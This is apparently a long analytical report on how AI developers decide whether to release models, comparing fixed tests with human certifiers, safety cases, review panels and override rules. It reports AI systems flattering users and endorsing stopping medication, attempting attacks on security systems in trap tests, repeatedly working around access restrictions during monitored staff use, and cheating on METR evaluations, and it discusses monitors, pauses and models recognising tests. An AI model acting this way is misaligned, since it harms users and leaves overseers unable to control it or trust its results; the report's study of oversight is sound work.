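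The new guidance also excludes generative AI (such as chatbots) and AI agents, because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance on effective challenge therefore does not cover these systems, but their developers can still borrow the idea. The regulators said in April that they planned to ask for information on how banks use these systems.

The 2011 test of influence would be the most useful part to borrow. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, so how often OpenAI has delayed, restricted or cancelled a release because of the group's objections would be a better measure of its power than its formal position.

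### Review panels at every stage

In banking, the challenger mostly examines a finished model. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) instead spreads human review over a system's whole life. Its scale, adapted from one NASA uses for spacecraft technology, has ten levels, from a first idea (Level 0) to a product in use (Level 9). Each level ends with a review gate, and the panel conducting the review changes as the project develops.

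| Level | Who reviews | What they mainly ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0: idea | The head of the research team | Is the mathematics valid, and might the idea be new or useful? |
| 1: first experiments | Members of the research team | Are the experiments rigorous? |
| 3: prototype | Colleagues from applied AI and engineering join | Is the software sound, and does the team track versions of its models and data? |
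| 4: proof of concept | Researchers, engineers, subject experts and product managers | Does it work on real data, and what are the privacy and security risks? |
| 8: ready to deploy | People representing everyone with a stake | Has the team validated every requirement, and should it deploy? |
| 9: in use | Owners and other stakeholders, at regular intervals | Has performance slipped, and should any part go back? |

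At the levels in between, reviewers check that the team can reproduce its research results (Level 2), that it has completed the checks it planned earlier (Level 5), that the product complies with the law (Level 6), and that its data and tests are adequate (Level 7). For Level 7, Lavin and colleagues recommend a scorecard such as the ML Test Score. Every panel also goes through the organisation's ethics checklist, because new reviewers may see problems that earlier ones missed.

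The panel can pass the project or list specific tasks that the team still has to do. It can also send all or part of the system back to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a "switchback". The team can send a component back itself if it finds a technical gap, and it must return to Level 7 or earlier if it changes any part of a system already in use. After a switchback, the component has to pass each level's review again. Switchbacks give reviewers a useful option between approval and refusal, since a panel may find it easier to return one faulty component than to cancel a product.

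The panels notice problems and also judge how much they matter. For each requirement, the team multiplies the probability of failure by the requirement's value on a scale from 1 to 10. A requirement with a 20 per cent chance of failure and a value of 8 has a risk of 1.6. The multiplication is simple, but somebody first has to set the values, deciding for example that protecting patients' records is worth 9 and a fast reply only 4.

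Lavin and colleagues describe their framework as "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot", and illustrate it with a project that uses night-sky cameras to find meteors. At Level 4, a mixed panel helped the team identify and overcome an imbalance in its data. Lavin and colleagues think the team would probably have missed the solution without reviewers from other fields. This is plausible, but it is the opinion of the people who designed the method, and they did not compare the project with one that had no panels. They also acknowledge that panels often send work back because of business needs and timing, not technical concerns.

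### How much experts disagree

If two qualified certifiers would decide the same case differently, the outcome depends on who is on duty. Jafari and colleagues measured such disagreement in a field where mistakes can be fatal. They invented messages from people with mental health problems and collected 360 replies from four AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three certified psychiatrists rated every reply on eight safety and quality factors, using the same instructions and rubric.

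The psychiatrists agreed very little. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and around 0 means their ratings have nothing in common. Researchers usually treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable score. Agreement was worst on replies about suicide and self-harm and best on replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. On one factor, the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance.

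The psychiatrists seem to have disagreed because their priorities differed, not because they were careless. Some were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach: one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised the person's culture. Averaging their scores would hide these differences. If two psychiatrists give a reply 5 and the third gives it 2, the average is 4, a score that none of them chose.

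The study involved only three psychiatrists, who rated single replies without knowing the patient's history and were not deciding whether to release a product. Even so, their disagreement weakens the argument about noticing, because three experts who all perceived a reply's safety accurately should have agreed more. It gives some support to the argument about weighing, since the psychiatrists seem to have disagreed partly about which risks to accept. A fixed test would not avoid the problem. It would apply one set of values consistently, but someone would still have to choose those values, and developers often build safety tests from expert ratings like these.

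Experts agree more when they can inspect what they are rating. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a trial in which two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 60 per cent of cases and were within one point in 96.7 per cent, although that is not a very demanding standard on a four-point scale. One recurring disagreement was over whether software enforced a security check that the documentation described. Further evidence could settle that kind of dispute, but not the question of how much risk a chatbot should take with a suicidal user.

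A company can also organise its reviews so that disagreement is visible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared AI companies' reports with a detailed standard, which required some subjective judgement. Usually, two of the three analysts assessed each evaluation separately and wrote down their reasons before all three discussed it. They voted in the few cases where they still disagreed, then invited the companies to object. This process prevents the first confident person in the meeting from deciding everyone else's view, though the final judgement may still be wrong.

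### Blame without power

A named certifier may serve mainly to absorb blame. For example, a head of safety might receive 400 pages on Thursday evening and have to sign by Friday morning, with no realistic way to refuse. If the product later hurts someone, the company can point to her signature, and the executives who set the deadline can say that they relied on her. Naming an accountable person has then made things worse, because the people with the most influence over the decision are harder to blame.

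Supporters can reply that this role is badly designed, and that the banking guidance shows how to design a better one. A certifier needs time, access to the evidence and the authority to refuse. Under the 2011 guidance, if a bank could not carry out a necessary review before using a model, for instance because it had too little data, staff were to record this and tell senior management. A certifier at an AI company could similarly list what she could not check, so that executives who went ahead would share responsibility for the gaps. If she has signed 50 releases and never changed one, outsiders should suspect that her signature is a formality, although all 50 may have been fine.

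Accountability may make even a powerful certifier too cautious. People will hold her responsible for a release that goes badly, but few will complain if her caution delays a useful medical product by six months. Asking her to justify refusals as well as approvals would only partly reduce this problem.

### Contesting a hunch

A developer whose model misses a threshold can argue that the test was faulty, but a certifier's bad feeling is much harder to dispute. The certifier may be right, like the nurses, but she may also dislike the team or be remembering a similar model that went wrong. Since her confidence proves little, letting her refuse without giving reasons would make mistakes and favouritism hard to detect.

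The research on nurses offers a partial answer. The nurses could not explain their skill in general terms, but when researchers asked about specific incidents, they described signs that other people could learn. A colleague could do the same with an uneasy tester by going through the conversations that bothered her and asking what she had expected instead. If she says the model agreed with a user's obviously bad plan, the team can test for that. This takes time, so it works only if the tester's unease is enough to postpone the release for a few days.

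Klein's "premortem" is a quicker way to draw out such doubts. Team members imagine that their project has already failed disastrously, and each spends two minutes writing down why. Kahneman and Klein recommend it because people tend to suppress objections once an organisation has committed to a plan.

Keeping records of overrides also helps. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to document cases in which staff overrode a model and to track how those decisions turned out. Meehl wanted much the same for experts who overrode a formula because they claimed to have seen a special circumstance, such as a broken leg. The 2026 guidance has no similar passage. An AI company could keep such a record, but with only a few major releases a year, it would take a long time to learn whether a certifier's objections were usually sound.

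Written reasons at least give other people something to challenge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, includes an invented example in which three of the eight members of a safety team disagree with the majority about how to interpret a model's risk. An outside panel studies both positions for three days and supports the majority by two votes to one. The chief executive and the head of safety accept that result, but because of the minority's concerns they schedule the next evaluation sooner and add monitoring. They also send all the positions to government institutes in Britain and the United States, so people with no stake in the release can read the dissent.

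## The case for combining tests with a certifier who can refuse

People who want to combine tests with judgement would have the team that built a system write an argument for why the test results are enough to justify release. A certifier would then try to refute the argument. If she succeeds, she can refuse the release even if every test score is acceptable.

Test scores alone don't establish that a system is ready for release, so they need to be accompanied by an argument. If a model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests, somebody still has to explain why the other 2 per cent are unlikely to lead to serious harm. If the certifier has doubts, she can point to the step in the argument she finds unconvincing, and the team can look for better evidence.

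This written argument, called a safety case, has to show that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The context matters because a chatbot that is safe for pharmacists may not be safe for their customers.

### A safety case for a pharmacy chatbot

A hypothetical pharmacy chain wants a chatbot to tell customers whether they can take two non-prescription medicines together. The team starts with the top claim that the chatbot is safe enough for adults to use on the chain's website while a pharmacist is on duty. It then divides this into sub-claims that, if all true, would make the top claim true, and gives evidence for each.

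| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Team's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot almost never calls a dangerous combination safe | No such mistake in 3,000 test questions | The test used the medicines' chemical names, but customers use brand names and misspell them | Tests 1,000 real customer questions, finds four mistakes, fixes the cause, and finds none in 1,000 new questions |
| It sends questions about children, pregnancy or prescription medicines to the pharmacist | It did so for all 500 test questions | The person who wrote the questions also wrote the chatbot's instructions | Asks an outside pharmacist to write 500 more, with the same result |
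| Staff can switch it off before a fault harms many people | In a drill, staff switched it off in four minutes | A manager announced the fault in the drill, but on a normal day someone would have to notice it | Has a pharmacist read 200 conversations a day |

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. "Customers use brand names" is a defeater because evaluators can test it, and in this example testing it exposes a fault. "The chatbot might be dangerous" is too vague to count, because nobody would know what to investigate.

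Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. They want teams to search for defeaters deliberately and record them in the safety case along with the answers. A team can refute a defeater with evidence, change the system to remove the problem, or make a narrower claim. The answers can be challenged too. If the team says the website corrects misspelled names, the certifier can ask whether it does so before the chatbot reads them.

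The certifier also has to check how much the evidence supports. By a common rule of thumb, if a system makes no mistakes in a number of independent trials, its true failure rate is probably below three divided by that number. The system made no mistakes on the 3,000 original questions, so its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 for questions that use chemical names. For realistic questions, the team has 1,000 trials without a mistake, so it can claim only a rate below 3 in 1,000. If customers ask about dangerous combinations 10,000 times a year, they could get as many as 30 dangerous answers. The certifier might reasonably demand a larger test before she signs.

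Some doubts will remain however long the team works. A customer may forget to mention a medicine she is already taking, even if the chatbot asks. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and ask whether the team has searched thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. The pharmacy team could record that customers also forget things at the counter, and promise to reconsider if pharmacists find more than one such case a month. The certifier then decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable, including whether several small ones add up to a large one.

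Researchers have proposed ways to express confidence in an assurance argument as a single number. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually supported a technique with an example that gave a plausible answer, not with a controlled experiment, so for now somebody has to judge the argument as a whole.

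### OpenAI's guidelines and the case for Astra

In its guidelines of 28 September 2026, OpenAI said companies should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which an advanced model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally, these documents would be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that this rigour is hard to achieve because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

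Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a "dissent report", looking for holes in the safety case and giving an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) lists them as the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. Those in charge of the run are also responsible for the safety case, which counts in their performance reviews.

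This is close to the arrangement supporters of a combined approach want, though it covers training rather than release. Three separate vetoes protect against one careless reviewer, but less well against a belief all three reviewers share, such as that a model must be safe because it resembles the last one. The dissent report is therefore probably more valuable than a fourth veto, as long as its writer has enough time and access to find something new.

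OpenAI had published a simpler argument of this kind on 1 September, when it explained why it considered Astra ready for release. The top claim was that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said such harm could happen if criminals used the model for hacking or if the model took harmful actions nobody had authorised.

OpenAI reported that, in a test of resistance to criminal use, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to get round its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of completing them. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none of them.

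Each result has an obvious weakness. Astra did not refuse 8.5 per cent of the hacking requests, so the claim about criminals also depends on the software that checks conversations and on closer monitoring of high-risk accounts. And Astra may have avoided the traps because it recognised them. In later guidelines, OpenAI asks teams to check whether models notice that they are in a test and change their behaviour.

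OpenAI did deal with one defeater openly. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of its ability to exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the test material might be in the training data. It built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor. This made the evidence of Astra's hacking ability much stronger. In the announcement, OpenAI also stated some limits of the safety results, including that the trap tests did not show how the model behaves in normal use. But it named nobody whose job had been to argue against the release, so a reader cannot tell how hard anyone tried to refute the case for it.

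### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can be long and expensive and still be wrong. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet's safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The team had finished it in March 2005, about 18 months before the accident.

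The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the review, which appeared in 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Most of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork and "tick-box" exercise.

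An AI company could easily make the same mistake. A team updating a chatbot that has had no serious incidents in two years may feel it already knows the chatbot is safe, and write the safety case to support that belief. A history without accidents is evidence of safety, but it is little evidence that a new ability will be safe or that the chatbot will be safe for a new group of users. The Nimrod flew successfully for decades with dormant fire risks.

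Bringing in outsiders did not solve the problem. Haddon-Cave told the Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference that the outsourced work had produced "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe". The review also criticised an independent adviser for signing off the work when this was plainly inappropriate. A second person's approval therefore gives little protection unless that person has tested the argument.

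The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the term "Paperwork Culture" for organisations whose employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. It gives the Nimrod as an example. The risk of such a culture is a serious objection to requiring safety cases by law or company policy, because a requirement guarantees only that the document will exist.

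Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and simpler. He suggested renaming them "risk cases", because their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and safety cases*, he compared building one to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude. A company cannot order people to have the right attitude, but it can at least reward those who find problems.

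### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases have a more basic problem than careless work. In 2011 she argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may give too little attention to how it could fail. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) points out that her complaints are similar to Haddon-Cave's.

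Her criticism also applies to the certifier. In a 2014 exchange among safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae summarised her view that a regulator who receives such an argument starts to think like the people presenting it and stops acting as an adversary. This could happen to anyone who reads 200 well-organised pages that all lead to the same conclusion.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist based in Germany, asked in reply why the engineers who review aircraft designs did not suffer from this bias "in spades". *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message to the same mailing list, reports that companies present the same evidence for the same equipment whether or not the regulator requires a safety case, and that the writer saw no systematic bias in how people assessed it. These are impressions, though from people who know the field. They suggest that safety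 cases may be no more biased than other forms of certification, but all of them could still be biased.

Leveson also seemed to suspect that industries favoured safety cases for commercial reasons. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* responds that safety cases were never a cheap or easy option, because companies had to take much more responsibility for managing their own risks. This answers the point about cost, but a company might still pay more for a process it controls to avoid a test it could fail.

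Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject objections that assume teams write safety cases only at the end of development, since a team can start one early and use it to guide the design. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and writes that research has shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

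Searching for defeaters is the best reply to Leveson, because it gives people the task she thinks they neglect. It works poorly if the people who write the safety case do all the searching. They will tend to list objections they can already answer, and the case will look more convincing than it should. Someone else should therefore look for defeaters, with or without AI tools, and get credit for finding them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI companies set up processes for reviewing safety cases as well as writing them, and that governments support outside organisations that could help.

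There is little evidence on whether any of this prevents accidents. Habli and colleagues note that researchers have mostly not tested the many claims supporters have made for safety cases. The argument for using safety cases with AI therefore depends on the reasoning above and on experience in other industries, some of which has been bad.

### Four rules for disagreement

Even with a good argument, the certifier's judgement may still conflict with the test results. A company should decide in advance how to handle such a conflict, and it has at least four options.

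| Rule | Tests passed, certifier uneasy | Test failed, certifier confident |
|---|---|---|
| Tests advise and a person decides | She can stop the release | She can approve the release |
| Passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient | Release is not automatic, but the rule does not settle who can stop it | No release |
| The certifier may stop a release but not waive a failed test | She can stop the release | No release |
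| Overrides are allowed with written reasons | She can stop the release if she records why | She can approve the release if she records why |

OpenAI broadly follows the rule that a person makes the final decision after considering test results. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves that decision to the company's leadership. This prevents a badly designed test from blocking a good system, but a confident leader can explain away a real failure as easily as a false one.

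*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pairs each threshold for danger with a threshold for protection that the company must meet. For example, a company might decide that if a model can complete a certain set of hacking tasks, its safeguards must block at least 99 per cent of attempts to misuse it. If the company cannot reach the required level of protection, it must pause development until it can, however confident its managers feel. The framework also calls for auditors who are isolated from peer pressure and can challenge decisions. But an auditor who has doubts and can only challenge a decision, not refuse it, might still be overruled.

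A certifier who can stop a release but not waive a failed test fits the combined view best, because the system then has to satisfy both the tests and a person. The certifier can stop the launch if an engineer discovers that the tests ran on last month's model, or if a tester has specific worries about the model's replies.

The obvious difficulty is a faulty test. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot fails because 40 of the model answers used for marking are wrong. The certifier cannot ignore the result, so the team has to correct the answers and run the test again. Someone outside the team should approve the correction, because the team could otherwise remove questions it finds hard by calling them faulty. This would delay the pharmacy chain by a day or two. The delay could be much harder to justify if the faulty test were a four-month laboratory study.

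Written overrides are more flexible in such cases, and they create the record of exceptions that Meehl and the bank regulators wanted. Their weakness is that a capable person can nearly always write down a reason, as the Nimrod team did many times. A company could make the rule safer by making it harder to approve a system that failed a test than to delay a release. A short note might be enough for a week's delay, while approval might need new evidence and a second signature.

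The right choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. For a spam filter that engineers can replace in minutes, written overrides are probably good enough. The case for making a failed test binding is stronger for a model that could help someone cause severe harm, because a delay is usually easier to reverse than a release.

### What happens while people are still arguing

A rule for disagreement also needs a default until the disagreement is settled. OpenAI adopted one in August 2026 for training and testing its advanced models. Software monitors the models and alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

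eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the process is "immediately halted" in such cases, which is stronger than OpenAI's wording. An expectation that people will pause something leaves room for them not to. The September guidelines call for an automatic pause, but only if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and acknowledging an alert is much easier than showing that it is false.

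The August rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Without it, a team could keep a model running for days while debating whether the alert was real. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

A company could apply the same principle to releases by holding a model back until someone has answered the certifier's objection. The 30-minute limit would not transfer well, though. Engineers can often check quickly whether a model has reached a forbidden server, but they may need weeks to find out whether it encourages unhealthy habits. If any doubt could stop a release until somebody disproved it, a stubborn certifier could block almost any release. She should therefore have to name a defeater that the team can investigate, and agree with them on what evidence would resolve it.

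### How much a second check adds

An invented example shows what a company gains and loses by letting either the tests or the certifier stop a release. Suppose 10 per cent of the models that teams put forward have a serious flaw. Tests catch 70 per cent of the flawed models and wrongly stop 5 per cent of the sound ones. The certifier catches 50 per cent of the flawed models and wrongly stops 10 per cent of the sound ones.

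Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are flawed and 900 are sound. The tests let through 30 flawed models and 855 sound ones. If the certifier's errors are independent of the tests', she catches half of the remaining flawed models, leaving 15. She also wrongly stops a tenth of the remaining sound ones, leaving about 770. So 15 of roughly 785 approved models are flawed, or 1.9 per cent. If she only repeats the test result, 30 of 885 are flawed, or 3.4 per cent.

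| Arrangement | Approved models that are flawed | Sound models wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone, or a certifier who repeats their result | 3.4% | 5% |
| Certifier alone | 5.8% | 10% |
| Either can stop a release, with independent errors | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Either can approve a release, with independent errors | 6.8% | 0.5% |

The certifier is useful here even though the tests are better than she is at everything. Grove and Meehl would always follow the formula, but under this arrangement the company holds a release if either the tests or the certifier objects, which can reduce harm even if the expert is usually less accurate than the formula. In the last row of the table, the arrangement is reversed so that the certifier can waive failed tests but cannot stop a release, and the share of flawed models is twice as high as with tests alone.

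For every 1,000 candidates, the certifier prevents 15 flawed releases but wrongly stops about 86 additional sound models, or nearly six for each flawed one she catches. Her veto is worth having if releasing a flawed model is at least six times as bad as holding back a sound one. That is easy to believe for a model that could help criminals attack hospitals, but less so for a slightly better spam filter.

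Real certifiers are unlikely to be fully independent of the tests, since they read the results and often share the team's assumptions. Suppose the certifier catches only 20 per cent of the flawed models that the tests miss, but wrongly stops as many sound ones as a fully independent certifier would. About 3.0 per cent of approved models are then flawed, hardly better than with tests alone, and she stops about 14 sound models for each flawed one she catches. For her to have a better chance of finding what the existing tests miss, the company would have to let her use the model herself, question the engineers and order new tests.

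## Whether tests can catch what nobody thought to test for

How much a certifier can add depends on why tests miss problems. The best-documented case of such a miss is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists examples that users reported, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

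OpenAI had put the update through its usual four kinds of check. Offline evaluations are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations mostly cover the harm a malicious user could do with the model and how it answers on topics like suicide. Expert testers talk to each new model, which OpenAI staff call a "vibe check". An A/B test gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

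The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some of the expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, so it had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

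The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training, so it shared the training's bias, and a more flattering model would tend to do better on it. This made it worse than a test that simply overlooks a fault, and good A/B results were poor evidence that the training had gone well. Some users also continued to like the model. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used it every day, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a revolt among them, partly because they found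 its successor cold.

OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Public test sets for sycophancy also existed, but nobody had made passing such a test a condition of release. This was a more ordinary failure than missing a danger nobody foresaw, and a routine checklist item, such as "for each rule in our guidelines, name the test that covers it", might have prevented it.

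### What the testers knew

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' vibe checks. The testers were right this time, but one case is weak evidence of how often such warnings are right. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind since May 2024, and its account doesn't mention how the testers felt about the earlier ones. Their unease about this one was nearly worthless as a signal if they had found something off every time, but they were very good judges if it was the only one that bothered them.

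It is also unclear what the testers had noticed. In OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Flattery is partly a matter of tone, so they may have sensed the sycophancy without recognising it, or they may have disliked a harmless change and been right only by luck that something was wrong.

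Press accounts are more critical of OpenAI. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder's summary of the investigation reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that management approved it anyway.

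If this is right, the testers named the problem, and their colleagues could have checked it in an afternoon by giving the model 20 terrible business plans and counting how many it praised. That would make the case much stronger evidence for human judgement, but it would also reflect much worse on how OpenAI used that judgement. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the release and what warnings the company's internal reports contained.

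### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In its first short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, it promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative signals alone and even when A/B results were good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

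Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept the promise to block launches. Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. OpenAI does not appear to have named any launch since then that it held back because of testers' impressions. This is weak evidence that it broke the promise, because companies rarely announce cancelled releases. But it does mean the promise offers the public little reassurance. OpenAI could fix this by publishing how many launches its testers objected to and what happened next, which would also give a first idea of how often testers raise false alarms.

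### Failures that appeared only in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a later case, involving a model that OpenAI had not released to the public. The model was trained to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI gave it to staff for limited, monitored use, it repeatedly worked around restrictions on what it was allowed to access or do, in ways that the pre-release evaluations had not captured.

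Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, so people designing tests for them had little reason to check what would happen if a model kept trying for an hour. OpenAI's controls also tended to evaluate actions one at a time, and each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to do better. It also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a person reviews it.

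Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It gave no percentages and acknowledged that the model will not always attempt the same thing again in a replay. Several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

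As with GPT-4o, people found the problem by using the model, but this time they were a limited group of staff whom OpenAI was monitoring. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything a model might do, so developers should pair testing with a limited release and the ability to pause it. That seems right for faults that show up quickly in employees' work. This approach would work less well for problems like unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, which may take months to develop and may never affect engineers who use the model to write code.

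The pause is also somewhat relevant to the 2025 promise, because OpenAI acted on evidence that did not come from its release metrics. However, staff could point to specific things the model had done, while OpenAI says the GPT-4o testers could not.

### Tests that have become too easy

Even when a test covers the right subject, its scores can become less informative. One reason is saturation, where models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them or shows the limits of what they can do.

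Saturation is a particular problem for tests meant to rule out a dangerous ability. Developers usually build these tests from tasks that are easier than the dangerous one, so a system that fails them can't do the dangerous task either, just as someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. Once a system passes, the test can't show whether it has the dangerous ability.

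Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a threshold for AI that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". A score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks would rule this out. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, according to its November 2025 system card. In February 2026 its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.612.

Opus 4.6 did far better than required on some other tests. In one, it had to speed up a piece of code, and Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold improvement would take an expert about 40 hours. The model achieved a 427-fold improvement with experimental tools, but only 190-fold with the standard ones. It still failed a few tests, including one on writing a compiler, where it passed 66 per cent of the harder cases and needed 90. Even so, Anthropic concluded that most of its automated evaluations could no longer help to rule out that the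 model had reached the threshold.

Outside evaluators have run into the same difficulty. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing harder ones. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

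### Tests that a model can cheat

A model can also get a good score without doing the work. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a flaw in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

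The result depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

It is hard to say which method is right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly but cheated because that was quicker. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

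Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would need them if METR ignored or accepted the cheating, but not if METR counted it as failure. A threshold set months in advance would have settled whether the model needed the safeguards only if someone had also set a rule for how to treat cheating.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on expert judgement, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

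METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If future models were caught cheating much less often, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

### Tests that a model recognises

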